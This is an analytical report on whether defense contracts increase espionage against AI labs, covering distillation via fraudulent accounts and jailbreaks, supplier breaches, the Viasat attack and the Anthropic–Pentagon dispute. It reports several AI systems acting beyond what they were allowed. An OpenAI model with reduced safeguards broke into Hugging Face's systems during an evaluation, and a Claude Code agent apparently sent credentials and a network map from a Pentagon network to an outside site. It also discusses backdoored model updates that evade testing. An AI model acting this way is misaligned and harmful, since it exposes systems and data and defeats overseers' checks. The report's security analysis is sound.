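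The best-known spy case at an AI developer is therefore legally a theft by an employee who wanted to start a business. The ruling leaves open whether Beijing would have benefited, but the theft doesn't seem to have had a military aim. The Pentagon gave Google a share of its cloud contract in December 2022, partway through the uploads, but the files that prosecutors described were about Google's own computing infrastructure.

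An attempt to hack OpenAI in May 2024 looks more like the work of a state. A group known as SweetSpecter emailed some of the company's employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The attached file would have installed software that could take screenshots and copy data. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), an outside source tipped the company off, and its filters had already kept the emails out of work inboxes. The hackers also wrote to employees' personal accounts, but OpenAI says less about those emails.

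Proofpoint, a security company that tracked the campaign, found that it targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. Proofpoint thinks the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. The evidence for a Chinese link was modest, consisting of traces of the Chinese language and a hacking tool of a type that Chinese-speaking groups typically use. Proofpoint said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the link and couldn't tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence.

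SweetSpecter is one case that counts against the argument that a defense agreement attracts intelligence services with no previous interest in AI. OpenAI says earlier reports described the group targeting political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Yet it was trying to break into OpenAI seven months before the company announced its partnership with Anduril.

### Copying models through customer accounts

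The largest recorded campaigns of the later period used the labs' ordinary commercial services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to hide it.

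MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. All three wanted the abilities that set Claude apart, such as writing code and using other software. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Military espionage would presumably have involved different requests.

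Anthropic's attribution is unusually specific. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms. Anthropic describes this evidence but does not reproduce it. Because it also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported, its claims about what drives Chinese progress warrant more caution than its attribution of the accounts.

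When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is among the most direct public evidence for the capability explanation, because the attacker was responding to a better product. Nobody has reported attackers responding like that to a defense agreement.

The US government then took up the accusation. In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum described coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Axios'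 *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation came as President Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions.

The NSA, FBI and CISA advisory of 8 September also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. It remains unclear how closely the Chinese state was involved. A congressional committee's report called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", according to ASIS International, while the agencies said only that the government was likely aware of it.

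These documents mostly mention military matters as a consequence of the copying. Anthropic warned that foreign labs could feed copied abilities into military and surveillance systems. The NSA's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, says that the six companies aim to train their own models and that Chinese progress in AI strengthens China's military. Both warnings would apply equally to a model whose maker had never dealt with the Pentagon. The announcement also says that the copying affects the defense industrial base and military systems that use AI, but it doesn't accuse the companies of trying to access a government copy of a model. Even Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, faces the same accusation as the others.

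The campaigns were under way well before four developers won Pentagon prototype contracts in July 2025. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. Supporters of the exposure claim could still point out that the agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024, just when the agreements began, and that the four developers MeriTalk lists as targets are the four that won the contracts. Meta's absence from that list is easy to explain without the contracts, since Llama is free to download.

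### Ways in through suppliers

In spring 2026 hackers planted a malicious version of LiteLLM, a free software library, and used it to breach Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hackers may have obtained the labs' training methods as well as personal data, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Because many companies use LiteLLM, the hackers probably weren't looking for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, and they may have learned whose secrets they had only after they got in.

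That April, a few people in a private Discord chat got access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in on the day the company announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The group collects information about unreleased models, and its members gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, which foreign agents would be unlikely to do. But if hobbyists could get in through a contractor, an intelligence service could have done so too.

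Two other break-ins turned out to have no hostile attacker. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and performed tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The company didn't know which model the agent used. About a week later OpenAI said that its own models had done it during an evaluation, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

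In September, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code while testing its security, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The test is relevant to how often attacks succeed, because a determined state team has at least as much skill as the researchers and fewer scruples, but it doesn't show who wants to attack OpenAI.

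### A Claude agent on a Pentagon network

The most clearly military case occurred on the customer's side. On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) relays the details. The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, and several intelligence agencies use it. The contractor gave the agent login credentials to write code and set up cloud servers, and the agent ran there for two months.

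During that time the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The US standards agency NIST had flagged the site as high risk, and a flaw in it could let hackers steer coding agents into stealing credentials. WIRED relied on anonymous sources. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations "without merit" but did not name the investigator. No report identifies anyone who collected the passwords.

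The Pentagon was the exposed party in this case, and Anthropic's agreements with the government played no part because the contractor used a personal account. Claude Code normally sends the material it works on to Anthropic's servers, so some of the Pentagon's sensitive information may have passed through the company's commercial systems. If soldiers and contractors bring their own AI tools to work, a lab can receive military data that it never agreed to handle. A spy who knew this would have a reason to search the lab's systems whether or not it had a contract, which complicates the comparison between labs that sign and labs that decline.

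### The two periods compared

| Date | Case | Attacker | What the attacker sought or took | Basis for attribution | Military aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google files | Linwei Ding, an employee | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Google's detection; trial evidence | None shown |
| By April 2023 | OpenAI forum | Unidentified hacker | Details of AI designs | OpenAI's own judgment that no state was involved | None known |
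| May 2024 | Emails to OpenAI staff | Suspected China-based group | Probably unpublished AI information | Outside tip; hacking tool; language traces | None known |
| 2024–2026 | Distillation | Six Chinese companies | Models' abilities | Account records; US agencies | Military benefit as a consequence |
| Spring 2026 | Mercor | Hackers who poisoned LiteLLM | Personal data; perhaps training methods | Breach traced to the library | None known |
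| April 2026 | Claude Mythos | Discord group | Use of an unreleased model | The group's own demonstration | None known |
| Reported October 2026 | Pentagon system | No known attacker | Passwords and a network map exposed | Anonymous sources; Accenture disputes them | Military system exposed |

Excluding the Pentagon system, which has no known attacker, there are three cases from before the agreements and three from after. Counting each of the six Chinese companies separately would make it three before and eight after, which still isn't much of a difference. If eleven independent cases were each equally likely to fall in either period, at least eight would fall in the later one about 11 percent of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since Anthropic says the companies it caught used similar methods.

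Besides better models, the growth of the AI companies and the businesses around them could also explain a rise in attacks. Mercor was only three years old when hackers breached it, so they could hardly have used it to reach the labs' secrets for most of the earlier period. This growth would have expanded a lab's attack surface even if the lab had turned down every military customer.

Better detection makes the later period look worse. Anthropic has built software that detects patterns of distillation across many accounts, and a lab without such tools might have mistaken the same traffic for heavy use by ordinary customers. Companies have also become more willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its forum breach for over a year, until anonymous sources told The New York Times in July 2024. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and then published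 its findings.

Delays in disclosure, by contrast, probably make the count for the later period too low, by an unknown amount. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion roughly 15 months before the newspaper reported it. If a similar delay applied now, an intrusion that a lab discovered after September 2025 could still be secret.

Figures for the wider technology industry provide a little evidence. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored intrusions against the sector to groups linked to China. It said technology had been the most targeted industry for several years, so the labs belonged to a heavily attacked industry before they signed any agreements. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), the campaigns reflected a sustained interest in technology and intellectual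 property. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Its percentage is a share of the total, so it can't show whether the number of attacks rose, and it doesn't compare companies that supply the Pentagon with companies that don't.

### What an attack on defense work would look like

Attackers' choice of targets is more informative than how often they attack. SweetSpecter targeted technical staff with emails about ChatGPT errors. A group seeking military information would have more reason to write to the cleared engineers OpenAI places with combatant commands, perhaps posing as an officer who needs help with the system. An intruder might ignore a lab's research and look for notes from the Pentagon's briefings or for the safety software intended for a classified network.

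American agencies sometimes announce that hackers are targeting the military. In August 2026, a joint advisory warned about QTFY, a group linked to China. Its title, as given in the American Hospital Association's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), lists the military among the group's targets. The title of the advisory on distillation, issued less than two weeks later, lists only "U.S. AI Companies" as victims.

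As of early December 2026, no foreign attacker is publicly known to have targeted an AI developer's cleared staff, its government deployments or the military data it holds. The closest case is the agent on NIPRNet, but it exposed the Pentagon's own passwords, and a contractor's carelessness would be enough to explain it.

This silence is only weak evidence that no such attempt has happened, as it is for state attacks in general. Federal contractors have to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but they report them to the government, and the Pentagon told WIRED that it doesn't comment on the status of its networks. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign service has made at least one such attempt since late 2024, and a 10 percent chance that the public would have heard by now if it had. Hearing nothing should then lower the first figure only to about 47 percent.

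## What happened to earlier military suppliers

Frontier AI developers have worked with the Pentagon for about two years, a short time for a spy operation to come to light. Arms makers and satellite operators have supplied armed forces for much longer, and more is known about who attacked them. Their experience helps predict what will happen to an AI lab if their attackers had motives that would also apply to the lab.

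### Suspicious contacts at cleared contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees about 13,000 facilities belonging to cleared contractors, who must report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger asking an engineer for details of a radar. The agency's director said it received more than 32,000 reports in 2024 and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious (ALXnow, *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*, 2025). HSToday reported a total of nearly 24,000 for the 2021 fiscal year.

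Reports rose by about a third, but employees with more security training probably report more harmless contacts too. The number of serious reports would be better evidence, but the published figures are too imprecise to show a trend. Another official, quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, said the agency narrowed about 30,000 contacts a year down to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. That is more than the director's figure, from a smaller total, so the two officials may have used different standards. For 2021, the agency said only that there were "thousands" of worrying incidents.

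If the serious reports in 2024 had been spread evenly, each facility would have had one every three or four years. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of how often foreign agents approach a military supplier, but it can't be used as the number of serious attempts in the earlier break-even formula. Many of the reports concern a first approach by email, which is far short of a theft, and they omit anything employees failed to notice.

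Most of the reported attempts to collect information used ordinary methods. DCSA (2026) found that 28 percent involved someone sending a résumé to a cleared company. Another 21 percent exploited experts, for example by offering to pay them for a consultation, and 16 percent exploited business dealings such as partnerships. People and organizations from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43 percent of reported incidents.

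The agency concluded that adversaries were shifting from purely technical attacks toward approaching people. That may be right, but an employee can spot an odd résumé much more easily than a hacker who has logged in with a stolen password. A tally of employee reports will therefore make approaches to people look more common than they are.

Software and aeronautic systems were among the technologies that foreign agents sought most. The agency's announcement doesn't separate AI from other software, so the figures don't show how much of the interest in software was in AI.

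### Why more reports don't prove more targeting

Companies without clearances don't have to report suspicious contacts to DCSA. Suppose foreign agents approach a cleared company and an uncleared one 20 times each, and employees at each notice half of them. The agency might receive ten reports from the first company and none from the second, even though the agents were equally interested in both.

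The same problem would affect any attempt to measure what happens when an AI developer takes on classified work. The developer starts filing reports when it gets its clearance, so its count of reports would jump in the first year even if no foreign service had changed its behavior. There would be no earlier count for comparison unless the developer had kept its own records.

The totals also depend on how strongly the agency encourages reporting. In January 2026 it launched a campaign to get employees to report more contacts, so a higher count for 2026 would be hard to interpret.

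These statistics are more useful for showing how spies might approach a lab. A foreign service that wanted to know how a military command uses a model could offer one of the lab's engineers a few hundred dollars for an hour of consulting. But it could also make the same offer to learn how the lab trains its models, or send résumés to a lab that had never dealt with the Pentagon.

### Russian hackers in contractors' email

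In February 2022 the FBI, the NSA and CISA reported that Russian state hackers had regularly targeted cleared contractors since at least January 2020, in attacks that employees could easily have missed (*Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks*, 2022). The hackers went after large companies and small subcontractors, and their victims included suppliers to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and intelligence programs. Some of the targeted companies developed missiles or designed aircraft. Others worked on software and data analytics, which is closer to what an AI developer does.

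The hackers mostly used ordinary methods. They guessed passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited known flaws that companies had not fixed. They concentrated on Microsoft 365, the widely used office software. In one case they logged in with an administrator's account and gave an existing application permission to read the company's internal web pages and email inboxes. They kept access to several networks for at least six months. When some victims reset the passwords of compromised accounts, the hackers switched to other accounts.

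They took sensitive but unclassified emails and documents. In one 2021 break-in, they took hundreds of documents about a company's products, its relationships with other countries, and its personnel and legal matters. The agencies said the thefts gave Russia "significant insight" into when American weapons would be ready and how the military planned to build its communications. They warned that Russia could use the material to adjust its own military plans and to find people to recruit.

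Much of this information was about the contractors' customer, and a company without military work wouldn't have had it. The advisory therefore supports the exposure claim better than the DCSA statistics do. It fits the prediction that a military customer will attract intelligence services that care little about the supplier's commercial products.

A lab's ordinary email could also be the weak point. When an OpenAI engineer at a combatant command writes to a colleague about a delayed installation, the message, even if unclassified, could reveal to a foreign service which command is adopting the system and what is going wrong. An isolated network would not protect a message sent from an ordinary office account. A clearance does not guarantee good security either, since officials documented more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors' facilities in fiscal year 2025, according to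 *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The agencies did not compare contractors with other companies, though, so they did not show that Russia attacked contractors more often. Their advisory cites a warning about a global password-guessing campaign by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, against company and cloud networks. Some contractors may have been hacked as part of a broad search for weak passwords. But the hackers repeatedly took emails and files over many months, so they must have valued the material.

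### The attack on Viasat

The American company Viasat shows what can happen to a commercial service that soldiers use. In early 2022, its KA-SAT satellite provided internet access to homes and businesses across Europe. It also connected Ukrainian military and police units, according to government contracts reviewed by Reuters and cited in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022).

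The attack began at about 3 a.m. UTC on 24 February, roughly an hour before Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how it worked:

1. Modems inside Ukraine flooded the network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for other customers to stay online.
2. An intruder exploited a badly configured remote-access device to enter the part of the network that Viasat's partner used to manage the service.
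3. From there, the intruder sent genuine management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect.

Most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline. The attack affected several thousand customers there and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It also affected 5,800 German wind turbines, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). The turbines kept running, but operators could no longer communicate with them remotely. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems and, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, was still fending off attempts to interfere with its service.

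On 10 May the United States, Britain, Canada, Estonia and the European Union blamed Russia. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia's malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) accused the Russian military specifically. The EU's declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), called the outages "indiscriminate". Russia routinely denies carrying out such attacks.

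The motive appears to have been military. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Russia meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) says the Ukrainian military was probably the main target. Both governments were supporting Ukraine, and the British announcement cites intelligence without presenting it, but the timing also suggests a military motive. Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had taken customers' data, which makes commercial spying unlikely.

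Russia may have gained little from the Viasat hack. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official, at first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean that the army couldn't coordinate. Zhora later explained in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that satellite links were only a backup and that the army relied mainly on landlines. Critics replied that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, where the backup would have mattered most once Russia jammed their radios. The Carnegie Endowment considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications.

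The hackers hit a consumer section of the network. A subsidiary of Eutelsat, KA-SAT's previous owner, was still running that section for Viasat under a temporary arrangement. The attack did not affect the government customers whose service Viasat managed directly. A company's household customers can therefore lose service, partly because of a weakness in a network that another company operates, while its own government service keeps running.

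Viasat normally sold KA-SAT service through distributors and didn't deal with users directly. It may have had no direct agreement with the Ukrainian units and may not have known which modems were theirs. If so, the network was worth attacking because soldiers used it, and Viasat could not have avoided the danger just by declining a defense contract.

### Russia's warning to satellite companies

Russia later explicitly linked military use to the risk of attack. On 26 October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior arms control official in the Russian foreign ministry, complained to a United Nations committee about the West's use of commercial satellites to help Ukraine. "Quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike," he said, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022).

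SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet service, and the imaging companies Maxar and Planet Labs were among the companies whose satellites had helped Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia says US satellites assisting Ukraine are legitimate targets* (2022). Vorontsov had made a similar statement in September, and SpaceNews noted that Starlink had already angered Russia.

TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the threat applied to commercial satellites only if they were used in the conflict. That condition brings the threat closer to the law of war than Iran's later threats against American companies in general, but "quasi-civilian" isn't a legal category.

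Russia had shown that it could destroy a satellite when it launched a missile at one of its own in 2021. But the threat may have been meant mainly to make companies and governments nervous. In October 2025 another Russian official, Boris Vasiliev, was still objecting to Ukraine's use of Starlink to control attack drones and boats. In his speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Low Orbit Satellite Internet Systems* (2025), he called for tighter international rules and did not threaten to attack.

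### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

An arms maker's most valuable secrets, such as missile designs, usually exist because a government paid for them. Attacks on arms makers therefore can't show how much of the danger comes from having a military customer and how much comes from the technology. An AI developer had its model weights before it signed a defense contract, and it would still have them if it left defense work. Thefts of weapon designs confirm that states steal valuable technology, but they are little help in estimating how much a contract adds to an AI developer's risk.

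The thefts of contractors' emails are more relevant. Labs that work with the Pentagon now discuss schedules, problems and military needs with it, just as the contractors did, so foreign intelligence services will probably look for that material. Russia is more likely to target these labs than it would be if they sold only to businesses. We don't know how much additional targeting to expect. A few extra attempts to read employees' email would add much less risk than a new team trying to steal model weights.

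The Viasat case suggests that an enemy could try to shut down a model just before an attack because soldiers depend on it, whether or not the model holds secrets. A model on a classified network would be harder to reach than a home modem, and an outage at the lab's commercial service wouldn't necessarily affect it. The Pentagon's widely used unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, may be an easier target.

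Such an attack achieves less if the military has something else to use. Ukraine had landlines, and the Pentagon has agreements with several AI companies. But it allowed months for the switch away from Claude, so units that had built their work around one model might struggle to replace it during a crisis.

The more the military relies on a model, the more reason an enemy has to disrupt it. An outage at the start of a war would gain the enemy almost nothing if the model helps an office summarize purchasing records, but much more if it helps a command plan operations, even if the two contracts are the same size. If a lab manages its military and commercial services through the same systems, an attacker who breaks into them to cut off a military command could also take hospitals and businesses offline, much as the attack on Viasat affected its civilian customers.

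Soldiers can also use a lab's model without the lab selling to an army. They could buy access through a reseller, as the Ukrainian units may have bought their satellite service through a distributor, or download a model such as Llama. A lab that turns down the Pentagon avoids the briefings and the embedded engineers, but an adversary could still have reason to disrupt it if enough soldiers came to depend on its product.

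These cases probably make military work look more dangerous than it is, because the news covers attacks on suppliers but not years without one. Vorontsov threatened a whole class of satellite operators, many of which may never have suffered a serious attack. A fair estimate of the risk would also count those companies and similar operators that had no military users.

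## Cases that separate the contract from the capability

The Pentagon wants to hire the companies with the best models, so it is usually hard to tell whether a spy came for the model or for the military work. A few cases make it easier to separate the two. In 2026 Anthropic lost much of its Pentagon business while its models kept improving. Several labs also made mathematical discoveries that an intelligence agency would want, though no military customer had ordered them. And Meta had been supplying the armed forces with a model that anyone could download.

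### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

Anthropic had close ties to the military before the dispute. DCSA, the agency that collects contractors' reports of suspicious contacts, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

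Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that a senior official conceded that replacing Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems would be massively disruptive. Even so, on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force a company to supply the government.

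Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. OpenAI signed its classified agreement the same day.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling | Latest position |
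|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal district court in California | 27 August: unlawful | Judgment for Anthropic, though the Pentagon may still choose other suppliers |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

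In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The Washington judges saw no constitutional violation and concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their ruling doesn't overturn the California judgment, but it gives the Pentagon a valid legal basis for keeping Claude out. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

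The designations are poor evidence about foreign spies. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic as the possible saboteur. By the time of the California ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was that officials didn't trust the company.

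### How much military information Anthropic had to lose

The California case also helps show how much a supplier learns about the military's use of its model. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores.

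Before the lawsuit, one person who spoke to Axios was confident that Anthropic could see enough to know that the Pentagon followed its rules, and another doubted it. The court evidence deserves more weight. If it is right, a spy who broke into Anthropic's network would not have found what commanders were asking Claude. The company had less military information to protect than an outsider might have assumed, so giving up the Pentagon's business also reduced its exposure by less.

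Sabotage differs because each new version of a model gives an attacker another chance. The government's lawyers eventually based much of their case on the danger of a "poisoned" update. The California court noted that cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it. Those tests could catch a model that had become generally unreliable, but they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers didn't know.

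A foreign saboteur inside Anthropic could have exploited the same weakness. A military customer closes that route when it stops accepting new Claude models, and this is probably the clearest way the break could reduce exposure. But one very important military customer kept accepting them.

### The NSA as a customer

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, is part of the Pentagon. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organizations. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too.

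By June the relationship had apparently grown closer. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) summarized a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence. It was unclear whether the agency was using the model to hack foreign targets.

Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with the evidence in the California case, where Anthropic described frequent contact with several agencies about Mythos. The judge thought this cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would sabotage its products.

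It also spoils the comparison between a lab with defense work and a lab without it. A foreign intelligence service would value an engineer who knows Anthropic's most restricted model and works inside the NSA at least as much as one who helps an army headquarters with its software. Anthropic lost customers in the armed forces but, if the reports are right, became more useful to an agency that foreign spies care about more.

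### Foreign interest after the break

OpenAI took on classified work on the day Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, which allows a rough comparison. The two companies had similarly capable models, but their official standing with the military moved in opposite directions. If contracts strongly affected whom adversaries pursue, adversaries' interest in OpenAI should have grown relative to their interest in Anthropic.

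Little of that is visible. China's security chief later named models from both companies as a threat, and the September advisory on distillation listed both companies among the victims. Iran left both off its March lists, and its later threat to OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus was about American ownership. The foreign interest that became public seems to have been driven by the companies' models rather than their contracts.

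This comparison is weaker than it looks, because public statements and customer accounts reveal almost nothing about spying on military work. A Russian agency could have reassigned spies from Anthropic to OpenAI in March, and these sources would not show it. OpenAI also had a Pentagon contract before February, and Anthropic's military work continued after the break because the armed forces had months to phase Claude out.

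The timing makes it even harder to isolate the contract's effect. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after the break. Spying on its military work could have fallen while attempts to steal its new model rose, leaving the total about the same.

The dispute also publicized Claude's value to the military. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", a remark that became public in court. Foreign governments could learn from news coverage that the military had used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro and would struggle to replace it. An intelligence service that had paid little attention to Anthropic might have started paying more just as the Pentagon was pushing the company out.

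Employees also still know what they learned under a contract after it is canceled. An engineer who attended a military briefing in 2025 could still describe it to a foreign agent in 2027. Foreign interest, if it falls, should therefore fall gradually as the information gets old and employees move on.

### Whether Anthropic lost the government's help

The break disrupted Anthropic's relations with the government at first. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Other agencies, including the State Department and the Treasury, stopped using Claude within days. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government from enforcing the measures in the case before her.

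Anthropic was soon in contact with security officials again, though the contact may never have stopped. It briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos to anyone outside the company, and its chief executive met White House staff on 17 April. In September, while the Washington designation was in force, the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly warned about Chinese companies copying Claude and competing models.

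That warning bears on the offset claim because it shows the government was willing to help protect a blacklisted company's technology, so this kind of help can't have depended on good standing with the Pentagon. But a public advisory takes less effort than any other help an agency can give. It isn't clear whether Anthropic kept its facility clearance, or whether it received the same private warnings about spies as OpenAI did. In most of the contacts described in court, Anthropic was helping the government.

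A lab with weaker models might have fared worse in the same position. Officials wanted Mythos, which gave them a reason to keep talking to Anthropic. They might have stopped talking to a company whose models they didn't need.

### Secrets that no army ordered

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If an AI model found a shortcut, whoever had the shortcut might be able to read other people's messages.

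In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing what unreleased models could do, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

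*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken common encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

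A stolen shortcut for breaking encryption could be valuable immediately. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. Upgrading encryption protects new messages but not those a foreign agency has already copied. The shortcut might also be easy to steal, since a mathematical idea can fit in a few pages.

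This case undercuts the best theoretical argument for the exposure claim, which was that military customers attract intelligence agencies with no commercial interest in AI. The lab's own research gave a foreign spy agency a reason to break in, because a code-breaking agency would want a way to read encrypted messages even if it didn't care about chatbots or which lab supplies the Pentagon.

This support is limited because officials feared theft, but no attempt has become public. The companies involved also had current or recent defense agreements, so nobody has seen how foreign services would treat a lab that made the same discovery without government ties. Still, the capability explanation requires only that a motive for theft exist without a contract, and in this case it plainly does.

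How long the motive lasts is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses independently, so a capable Chinese lab might do the same. A state that expects to make the discovery itself in six months has less reason to risk a theft, unless having it six months sooner matters a great deal.

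### When a discovery brings the government in

The labs' cooperation with the government may itself have added some exposure, because more people knew about the weaknesses once the labs reported them. When the NSA issued its public warning on 2 December, every foreign intelligence service learned that there were weaknesses to find. The agency named neither the companies nor the vulnerable algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves and ruled out the post-quantum standards, which narrows the search a little.

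That downside was probably worth accepting, because organizations can't replace weak encryption unless they know they need to. Anthropic also said the two companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the NSA is considering security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptography and wants to see significant findings first. The report's sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused such research at the agency's request, but VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

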